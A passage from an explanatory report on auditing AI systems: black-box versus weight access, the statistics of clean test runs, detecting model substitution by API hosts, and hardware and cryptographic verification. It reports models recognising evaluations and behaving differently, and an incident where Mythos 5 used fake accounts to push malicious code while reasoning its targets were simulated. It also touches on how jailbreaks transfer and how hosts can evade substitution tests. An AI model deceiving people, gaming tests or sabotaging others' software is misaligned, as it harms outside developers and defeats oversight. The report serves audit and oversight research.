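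The screening firm's tool is fairly similar. It returns "interview" or "reject", so the firm can compare the rates for men and women. However, recruiters' past decisions are a weaker standard than a politician's known sex. The language model behind the tool is much harder to audit, because people can ask it anything, many of their questions have no single right answer, and nobody has a complete list of the groups or subjects on which it might fail.

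### The objections to relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box testing cannot support a rigorous audit of an AI system. One reason is the number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10⁸⁹ different 20-token prompts. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss failures that ordinary questions do not provoke. A backdoor, for example, is behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, which a tester is very unlikely to type by chance.

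A tester cannot examine the parts of a hosted service separately. If a harmful request is refused, the model may have declined it, or a filter may have blocked it before it reached the model. The response looks the same either way, but the risk differs. A model that would have complied is safe only while the filter works, and the host can change the filter at any time.

An audit's results depend heavily on the questions asked. The claim that GPT-4 had lost the ability to recognise primes came from a test that contained only primes. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. They also say that a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault.

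Their last major objection concerns explanations. Methods based on varying an input and observing the output often fail to identify what caused a decision, and a dishonest vendor can exploit them to make a harmful decision look innocent. A language model's stated reasons are also unreliable. An applicant who asks why the screening firm rejected them may therefore get a plausible but wrong explanation.

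### What the weights and the records add

A tester who has the model's weights can calculate which small changes to the input would make a harmful answer more likely, and keep making them. This is harder with text than with images because a word cannot change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found workable approximations. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person guessing at attacks would probably never try them.

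An auditor without access to a hosted model's weights can develop attacks on an open-weight model and then try them on the hosted one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed this way. But if such an attack fails, the hosted model may still be vulnerable to one calculated from its own weights.

When a model refuses to discuss a dangerous subject, fine-tuning it on a few examples can reveal whether it knows nothing about the subject or knows a great deal and has learned to refuse. Studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that a small number of harmful examples could undo a model's safety training almost entirely. This result matters most if the weights might leak or if the developer sells fine-tuning.

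Auditors can also look for information inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, here a tendency to give conservatives and liberals the answers they seem to want. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect answers and look for a pattern, but with access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can train a classifier to detect whether the user mentioned being conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model has probably not kept the information it would need to pander. This is not proof, because a classifier may miss information that the model stores in an unfamiliar form. Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect and say that nobody yet knows how to analyse a whole large model thoroughly.

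Outside-the-box information, such as training data and development records, can reveal faults that no test of the model would. Researchers found child abuse images and hateful material in widely used training datasets because they could search the data. More recently, outsiders learned from OpenAI that it had accidentally exposed reasoning text to its automated graders. Records also help auditors decide what to test. If the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one narrow group, an auditor can check the model for that group's prejudices.

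However, more access does not always produce a better result. Lau and colleagues compared their text-only test for contaminated training data with the best method that uses log-probabilities. When both wrongly flagged 5% of the collections a model had not seen, the text-only test caught 89% of the collections the model had seen, while the log-probability method caught 70%.

### The argument for starting with queries

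Developers have reasons to prefer black-box audits. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system's performance than reading its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is reasonable if it means only that source code is a poor guide to a trained model's behaviour, which depends on the weights. But it does not follow that queries are better than access to the weights, or that an auditor should have to choose between them.

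Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, make a more careful case for queries by asking what each kind of access can prove. Someone who has only the training data cannot tell how the finished model behaves, because the same data can produce models that differ greatly in accuracy and fairness, depending on the rest of the training. Nor can someone who has only the training procedure or a description of the model's structure.

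| Access to | What an auditor can learn | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether groups are missing or unsuitable material is present | How the finished model behaves |
| Training procedure | What the developer rewarded and which checks it ran | How the finished model behaves |
| Structure without weights | Which parts the system has and how they connect | How the finished model behaves |
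| Finished model, through queries | What it does with the inputs tested | Other inputs, and why the developer built it that way |
| Finished model, with weights | Its internal computations as well | Why the developer built it that way |

Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access. They compare this to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well. Queries produce evidence about the actual product without exposing trade secrets, and the same test works on many models, even after a developer changes the design. Auditors can also test situations that have not yet come up in real use.

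In one of their own examples, queries would have been a slow way to find the problem. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the formula could have questioned that weighting at once.

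The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries are not always enough, and Casper and colleagues do not propose abandoning them. They differ over how much more access an auditor should normally get. Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary, since an audit that many companies must undergo cannot be tailored to each system. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would match the access to the question. An auditor can compare the screening tool's invitation rates using only queries, but needs the weights to find out whether the model's safeguards survive fine-tuning. Only the developer can provide the weights, even if the firm is the one under audit.

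### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test, in which one side's claim stands unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The outcome can depend on which side's claim is presumed true at the start.

Suppose a rule says that the screening tool's invitation rates for men and women may differ by at most five percentage points. An auditor runs 1,000 applications from each group, and the tool invites 20% of the men and 17% of the women. With a 95% margin for sampling error, the true gap could be anything from zero to 6.4 points in the men's favour. This evidence neither establishes nor rules out a gap above five points, so the tool passes if the auditor presumes that it complies and fails if the auditor presumes that it breaks the rule.

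Running the test with 10,000 applications from each group would cost $600. The same invitation rates would then put the gap between 1.9 and 4.1 points, and the tool would pass under either presumption. A company that benefits from the presumption of compliance has little reason to pay for the larger test or supply the data for it. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools, calls for statistically significant results without specifying which claim the auditor should try to reject. Cen and Alur point out that a statistically significant result can only count against the presumption. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair, no amount of data can produce a statistically significant confirmation that it is.

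Hosted models change, so auditors have to test them repeatedly, which makes a false failure more likely. If each audit has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a compliant tool, 20 independent audits have a 64% chance of failing it at least once.

### How much a clean test run proves

Comparing invitation rates is easy partly because invitations are common. An auditor looking for rare and serious failures may run a long test and see none.

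Let p be the probability that a request leads to a failure. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If 1,000 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. A service that receives ten million requests could therefore produce 30,000 failures without contradicting the test. The true rate may be far lower, but the test does not establish that. If one request in 10,000 leads to a failure, 1,000 trials will miss the problem about 90% of the time, while ten million requests will produce about 1,000 failures.

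Halving the bound takes twice as many clean trials. Lowering it to one in a million takes three million, which would cost $90,000 at the screening firm's three cents each. A developer could easily afford that, but a university group or a charity might not.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions, and a failure of any of them usually makes the real bound worse:

- The trials are independent. If an auditor writes 50 prompts and rewords each one 20 times, and the rewordings always succeed or fail together, the test has only 50 trials and the bound rises from 0.3% to 5.8%.
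- The test prompts are a random sample of real use. A test in formal English says little about requests in slang or in Bengali.
- The auditor recognises every failure. If the grading misses half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6%.
- The service stays the same. A new filter or system prompt can make the old result irrelevant.
- The model behaves in the test as it would in real use.

Attackers break the second assumption on purpose. A jailbreak may never appear in a random sample of ordinary requests yet work every time for someone who knows it. Auditors therefore also search for failures, choosing each prompt based on earlier answers. Cen and Alur note that this search finds more problems for the same number of queries. But its prompts are no longer a random sample, so if the search finds nothing, the auditor cannot use 3/n to say how rare failures are.

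Casper and colleagues write that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Cen and Alur agree that an audit needs assumptions and want auditors to state them. An auditor can check some of these assumptions with a better sample or more careful grading, but one has become much harder to check.

### Models that suspect a test

Cen and Alur give another reason for preferring queries. People in a firm's hiring department can behave better while an auditor is watching, whereas a black-box test of an AI system is, in their view, guaranteed to reflect how it would behave in practice. That was a reasonable description of a face classifier, but it no longer fits the most capable language models.

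In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a system's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. This awareness may be stated in the model's answer or chain of thought, or be visible only in its internal activity. It doesn't distort the test's results if the model behaves the same way regardless, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. But a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

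The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before their release. In December 2026, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developer intends, not how capable it is.

The figure does not show that the model concluded each time that it was in a test, or that it changed its behaviour. A model that suspects a test just as often in ordinary use might behave the same way there. But in the worst case, the model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test. Then only 40 of 1,000 clean trials are informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 7%.

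Anthropic has looked for evaluation awareness inside the model by having an investigator review each test transcript with interpretability tools. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape what it did. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures cannot be compared directly with AISI's 96%, which comes from different tests and a lower standard. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers do not know how much to adjust the safety results.

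An outside tester who only reads a model's answers would often miss that it had recognised the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for developers, argues that outside evaluators now need white-box access for this reason. With the weights, researchers can use steering, which changes the model's internal activity as it runs. They can weaken the pattern associated with being in a test and see whether the model then behaves worse. Evaluators did this with an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview. Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, and three of its staff helped write Casper and colleagues'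 paper, but querying cannot replace this experiment. A tester without the weights can make prompts more realistic but cannot rule out that the model recognized the test.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real events as a test. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software owned by people outside the test. It used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve the code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

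Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

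Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model had reasoned that the situation wasn't real. Good behaviour deserves less weight. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of tests. Counting good and bad answers cannot settle this, because both explanations predict the same answers.

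AISI expects outside checks to get harder. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) described how the foundations of AI oversight might erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that help people monitor models were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

### Permission to test

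A tester with a good method still needs an account, which the host can close. Gender Shades needed only access that any software developer could buy. Of the nine developers whose terms Abraham and Bucknall examined in 2026, six restrict benchmarking or have broader rules that could cover it. Cohere, which ranked second in the same study for the transparency of its documents, explicitly forbids using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes" other than those it allows. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI instead restrict the use of their services for competing products. A university that compares models is not obviously building a competitor, but it depends on the company to read the clause that way.

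Anthropic used such a clause in July 2025 to withdraw OpenAI's access to its API. Press reports at the time, which Abraham and Bucknall cite, listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The case shows that a developer will enforce these terms, and that the company under examination decides whether someone has broken them. Because OpenAI is a direct rival, the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic or a charity.

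In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith. Developers would promise not to sue them or suspend their accounts for the research. The idea resembles the protection many software companies offer people who find and report security flaws. A safe harbour matters most for tests of safeguards, because a researcher who checks whether a model will produce forbidden material has to ask for it, and to the host this looks the same as misuse.

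The proposal relied on companies to adopt it voluntarily, and in August 2026 most of the terms that Abraham and Bucknall read were still restrictive. Their count does not show how many companies have adopted the proposal, because a developer can keep a restrictive clause and exempt researchers separately. Abraham and Bucknall now want regulators to create a safe harbour for benchmarking that serves governance, auditing or academic research. They suggest that testers might have to disclose their methods, notify the developer within a fixed period and have no commercial purpose.

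The last condition would exclude many professional auditors. If the screening firm paid a consultancy to test its hiring tool, the consultancy might not qualify, even though it was checking for discrimination and had no interest in building a rival model. A safe harbour would also protect only tests a customer can already run, and would not give anyone the weights needed to find out whether a model had recognised the test.

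## Testing which model an API is serving, from late 2024

A customer who asked a host for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 was paying to use a model with 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, those weights take about 810 gigabytes of memory. A host that rounds them to 8 bits needs half as much, and a host that runs the 70-billion-weight version instead needs only 140 gigabytes. All three produce plausible text, so a host could save on hardware by running one of the smaller versions under the same advertised name and price.

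Model substitution means answering requests with a different model from the one advertised. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, note that a host may do this to save money, or because the requested model is busy and another has spare capacity. Quantisation, which rounds the model's weights, is a borderline case because the host runs the right model in a compressed form that may answer slightly worse. The log-probability check for silent updates does not help much here, because it only shows whether an endpoint has changed since the last check. A host that substituted a model on the first day and kept it would pass.

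### Comparing two sets of answers

For an open-weight model, a tester can run the original weights and compare their answers with the API's. The answers vary from run to run, so the tester has to compare distributions, not single replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this in five steps:

1. Choose some prompts. They used 25 short fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens.
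2. Collect one set of answers from the original weights and another from the API, with the same settings. Ten answers per prompt give 250 in each set.
3. State the null hypothesis, which is that the API gives every possible answer to every prompt with the same probability as the original weights.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets.
5. Work out how large that distance could be by chance, and reject the null hypothesis if the measured distance is larger than almost all such values.

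The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which depends on a rule for scoring how similar two answers are. Statisticians call such a rule a kernel. The squared distance is

D = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

If the two sets come from the same model, an answer from A resembles the answers in B as much as the others in A, and D is close to zero. Gao and colleagues used a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" match at two of three positions.

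Suppose every answer is a single token. The original weights produce "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, while the API produces them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3.

- Two answers from the original weights match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.
- Two answers from the API match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.
- One answer from each matches with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

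So D = 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

With only a few hundred answers, D is rarely exactly zero even if the host is honest. A permutation test, which Chauvin and colleagues used to detect silent updates, repeatedly shuffles the answers and splits them at random to show how large D could be by chance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D at least as large as the real one, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues instead drew many fresh pairs of samples from the original weights, which can be more sensitive but requires more computing.

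The Hamming kernel ignores how tokens combine. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. The two models never give the same answer, but D is zero because both are equally likely to produce "yes" or "no" at each position. A kernel that compares whole answers would detect the difference, but it needs far more data because two 50-token answers are rarely identical even when they come from the same model.

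### Eleven of 31 endpoints

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. With ten answers per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% against versions that Gao and colleagues had quantised or watermarked (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as a particular host's). Power varied widely between versions. The test detected 4-bit versions of four Llama models at least 93% of the time, but it flagged an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely more often than it flagged the unaltered model. It detected a completely different model every time, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where the rate was about 75%.

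In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine hosts, each serving one of four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights.

| Host | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
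| Azure, Deepinfra and Together | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Each audit cost less than a dollar. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together, whose endpoints all passed, and state that no host saw the results before publication.

The eleven results show that customers were getting something other than Meta's weights run in the standard way, but they do not show fraud. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Perplexity may still have been running the right model, but with less randomness than the customer requested, and the test is very sensitive to that setting. In the samples that Gao and colleagues printed, Perplexity's continuations of one prompt all began with the same publisher and year, whereas those from Meta's weights varied. The hidden text that a host wraps around each prompt can also change the answers. Passing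 the test does not prove that a host runs the weights uncompressed, since Together had disclosed that it used quantisation and still passed every test.

### What each kind of evidence can detect

Cai and colleagues asked how well such methods would work against a host trying to avoid detection. They tested several on models they had quantised themselves.

| Evidence | What it can detect | Where it fails |
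|---|---|---|
| Writing style, judged by a trained classifier | Different model families (about 98% accuracy in earlier work) and different sizes within a family (about 80%) | Accuracy on 8-bit copies was about 50%, the same as guessing |
| The model's own answer to "Who are you?" | Usually the model family and its developer | It rarely reveals size or precision, and a system prompt can make the model give a false name |
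| The two-sample test | Complete replacement of some large models by 8-bit copies | Smaller models, and hosts that replace only some answers |
| Benchmark scores | Large losses of ability | An 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a general knowledge test, against 78.2% for the original |
| Log-probabilities | Small changes to the weights | The host has to return them, and the tester needs the original weights |

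A host can defeat the two-sample test by using a different model to answer a random share of requests. When an 8-bit copy of the model produced 20% of the answers, the test flagged the host about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest host. A host can defeat a benchmark by recognising the published questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

Comparing the text word for word doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 prompts to several APIs and to their own copies of the same models. The outputs never matched exactly. Different chips and software add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, and once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

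### Allowing for honest differences

Honest hosts also choose different settings. They set their own temperature, exclude very unlikely tokens, penalise repetition or add a system prompt, usually without documenting it. A test that compares a host with one standard configuration can wrongly flag a host that runs the right model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a test from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, starts from a list of configurations that its developers consider legitimate and flags a host only if none of them would explain the host's answers.

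A new setting usually shifts all of a host's answers a little, whereas a host that sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model produces a few answers that stand out. To find them, the tester runs the advertised model over each answer and adds up how surprising its tokens are. The surprise of a token is its log-probability with the sign reversed. The tester then calculates

z = (observed surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation,

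where the expected value and standard deviation describe text that the model itself would generate. If an answer has a total surprise of 60 and the model would expect 45 with a standard deviation of 4, then z = 3.75.

The tester first finds the temperature at which the z-scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero, which removes most of any shift common to all of them. The tester then counts the answers with z above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the tester generates honest answers locally under 16 to 19 configurations and finds, for each configuration, the count that only 5% of honest batches exceed. The largest of these counts becomes the threshold, which ranged from 5 to 8 answers out of 200.

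Mei and colleagues tried this on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, at 26 endpoints that they classed as honest. They then simulated hosts that answered 10% of 200 requests with a different model. The main substitute was the previous release of the same model for Qwen and a cheaper model from the same family for Gemma.

| Advertised model and type of answer | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest endpoint | Detection rate |
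|---|---|---|
| Qwen, up to 30 tokens | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen, up to 400 tokens | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma, up to 30 tokens | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma, up to 400 tokens | 6.9% | 100% |

With other substitutes included, the detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations. One audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees and used a few minutes of graphics processor time.

On the short answers, Mei and colleagues also ran the two-sample test and another earlier method, after adjusting both to tolerate the same list of configurations. Neither detected the substitutions. The two-sample test had only two answers per prompt, but it also detected nothing in a separate trial with ten, even when the host substituted 25% of the answers. This is consistent with the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues measured, because they tested complete replacement against a single reference, and the test loses sensitivity when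 it has to tolerate many settings.

API-TAIL also has serious gaps. When Mei and colleagues took the previous Qwen release's answers from its developer's platform, the test caught at most 7% of the simulated hosts on long answers, even with 400 requests, a quarter of them substituted. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, it also flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt.

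The results depend on which model versions and settings the tester lists as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues removed repetition penalties from the list, the false-alarm rate at the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27% on short answers. The list for Qwen included 4-bit versions, so a host could compress the model heavily and still pass. A customer who considers that unacceptable would need a list that excludes them.

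### Unofficial resellers

OpenAI does not offer its API in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and many researchers elsewhere find official prices too high. Unofficial resellers offer these customers access to the same models, often at a discount. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call such services shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). Starting from code published with papers at two conferences in 2024, they found 17 of these services, which were used in 187 papers, 116 of them published in peer-reviewed venues. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the study appeared.

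Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap to test eight advertised models at each of three services. LLMmap sends a set of chosen questions and finds the model in its database whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. For example, GPT-4o-mini at one service most closely matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and GPT-5 at two services most closely matched GLM-4-9B, which has nine billion weights.

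To measure LLMmap's error rate, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three that served the model they advertised and three that did not. LLMmap wrongly flagged the first three 3% of the time. If that rate applied to the resellers, false alarms would be very unlikely to explain 11 failures out of 24. But *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a competing method, reports that LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 official endpoints. At that rate, seven or eight out of 24 endpoints would fail even if all of them served the advertised model.

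It is also doubtful that the two GPT-5 endpoints were serving GLM-4-9B. They scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, and a model with nine billion weights would probably have done far worse. LLMmap can only name models in its database, so it may name the wrong substitute even when it correctly detects a substitution.

A model can pass the identity test and still perform badly. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the official Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly, but the versions from all three resellers answered only about 37% correctly. LLMmap identified all three as the genuine model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers turned off Gemini's reasoning or sharply reduced it to save money. If so, the resellers named the model accurately, but anyone who built a medical tool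 on their versions would have got much less accurate answers than the official API provides.

Safety research can go wrong in the same way. In one jailbreak test, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the resellers' versions scored 0.67 to 0.68. A researcher who used a reseller would have reported that Google's model was safer than it was.

### Obscure facts as a fingerprint

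Fang and colleagues look for questions near the limit of a model's knowledge. Most models give the same answers about well-known facts, and a model asked about an extremely obscure fact gives a different answer each time. For some facts in between, one model gives the same answer repeatedly while other models give different ones. A consistently wrong answer, such as the same wrong year for the opening of a minor bridge, is as useful for identification as a correct one.

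The tester uses the official API to generate hundreds of these questions, all with numerical answers, and keeps those that the model answers consistently when the wording or settings change. The tester then asks them again to measure how often the official API's answers change. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they changed on 1.3% of 224 questions. Finally, the tester sends the questions to the reseller and checks whether its answers differ from the official ones significantly more often than this inconsistency would explain. For Sonnet, one reseller's answers differed on 2.2% of the questions, well within the range that the inconsistency could explain, while another's differed on 43.8%.

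In a trial with 16 commercial models, the method caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement model was in the same price class or a cheaper one, with no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine endpoints. With so few checks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. A later round with newer models added 28 checks without a false alarm, which lowers the upper bound to about 7%.

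Fang and colleagues also varied system prompts, temperature and the documents supplied with each question. Their method again caught every substitution and raised no false alarms. The two-sample test also caught every substitution but raised false alarms in 29 of 30 honest cases. This supports Mei and colleagues' concern about honest differences in settings.

The fingerprint needs only the official API, so it works on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, for which one audit costs about $0.67. API-TAIL has to run the advertised model's weights, so it works only on open-weight models, but it is often better at catching a host that cheats occasionally. For Fang and colleagues to catch a host that mixed in another model 95% of the time, they needed two rounds of questions, and the substitution rate had to reach 15% to 34% for cheap substitutes or 22% to 55% for models of similar quality.

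When they audited resellers, 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms gave answers inconsistent with the official ones. Six of the seven advertised a Claude model. Several resellers sold the same Claude models at two prices. For Claude Opus 4.6, the cheaper version failed on five of seven platforms and the more expensive one on only one. Zhang and colleagues had found no relationship between price and quality across their 24 endpoints, but they compared different models and services, which makes one harder to detect.

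A reseller that recognised the test questions could forward them to the genuine model, so the tester has to keep them private and replace them regularly. The questions also test only factual recall, so a reseller that ran the right model with less reasoning, as may have happened with Gemini, might well pass.

### Why these tests cannot check the developer

All these methods compare an endpoint with a trusted reference, which is the published weights for an open-weight model and the developer's own API for a closed one. A tester can therefore check whether a reseller's GPT-6 Astra behaves like OpenAI's, but has no independent reference for OpenAI's own API. Repeated tests can reveal that the official model has changed, but if the developer had served a compressed version from the first day, the tester would have recorded it as the genuine one.

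The screening firm is in this position when it buys directly from a developer. It can measure whether the model rejects good applicants, but it cannot confirm that this is the same model the developer tested for safety. That would require evidence that only the host can produce.

### Rerunning a sample of requests

The simplest form of host cooperation is to let an auditor who has the model's weights rerun some requests. The host has to record its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check. If the host substitutes another model for 10% of requests, and a rerun reliably reveals this, the chance that 100 random reruns all miss the substitution is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. A rerun costs about as much as answering the original request, so checking 1% of traffic would add roughly 1% to the host's computing bill.

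Exact comparison fails because of the rounding differences that Cai and colleagues observed. In one solution, TOPLOC, the host records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity with each answer, and the auditor recomputes the activity and accepts small differences. In another, several hosts run the same request and settle disputes by finding the step where their results diverge. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, this needs only one honest host, but the hosts must first make their calculations exactly reproducible.

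Both solutions require a second party to have the weights. For a closed model, that party must be an auditor whom the developer trusts with the weights or who works on the developer's own machines.

### Hardware that identifies the model

Some processors contain a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Before running a model, the hardware computes a content hash of the software and weights loaded into this area, like the hashes Replicate uses to identify versions. It then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one published for the advertised model. This process is called attestation.

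Nvidia has built this feature into its two recent generations of data-centre chips, Hopper and Blackwell. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with Llama 3 8B on one Hopper chip. With 64 requests running at once, the chip produced 943 tokens a second in protected mode and 971 without it, a drop of about 3%. With one request at a time, the drop was 15%. These figures come from a small model in 2025, so they do not measure the slowdown for a much larger model spread over many chips.

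Attestation covers every request with the least overhead, but the customer has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody breaches the protected area. The customer also needs to know what the signed code should be. For an open-weight model, anyone can calculate it from the download if the host's software is also public. For a closed model, the developer announces the code, so an independent party has to confirm that it belongs to the model the developer evaluated.

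### Proving the calculation

With a cryptographic proof, users don't have to trust a chip. The host publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them, and gives each answer with a proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. A proof that reveals nothing else about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers called matrices. Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The host claims that their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies step by step:

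- B times r is (17, 23), and A times that is (63, 143).
- C times r is also (63, 143), so the claim passes.

If the host had changed the 50 to 51, the last number would have been 145 and the check would have failed. When the random numbers come from a large range, a false claim almost never passes. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. Most provers for large models rely on a related procedure called sumcheck, which checks a long sum with a series of short random challenges.

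The host has to do much more work than the checker, because it must turn every step into equations between whole numbers and account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to process 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system from the company MoonMath.ai, proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one newer graphics processor. This took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but cost only 6.4 cents because running a model of that size is so cheap.

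If the screening firm used that model, proving one of its 1,800-token decisions would cost about three cents at that rate. The proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on a single processor core. An auditor could accept that file size and delay, though a recruiter would find them inconvenient.

Sable is also not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits only open-weight models. The host also has to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary calculations depend on rounding. This version's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time, though two related models lost less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

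Anthropic has built a zero-knowledge system called FlashProve. Solberg describes a demonstration with Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that has about 400 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. On one Nvidia H100 chip, FlashProve handled about 111 tokens a second in batches, and each proof was 18.8 megabytes. But by default, a proof covers only one generated token. It does not check random sampling, and a host could cut an answer short without failing the check. Sable covers the whole answer, including the random choices and where the model stopped.

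*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes another way to save work, in which the host commits to the intermediate results of the whole calculation and then proves only some randomly chosen parts. For TinyLlama, a small open-weight model, proving 7 of the 47 parts took 22% of the time needed to prove them all. A host that had swapped the entire model would probably fail on any part. But if it had altered only one of the 45 parts subject to random sampling, the chance of detection would be 11% per request, because each request samples five of them.

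*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks only the values along a path through the network, so the host does not prove every step. Committing to the calculation took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with seven billion weights, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a full calculation with the same model.

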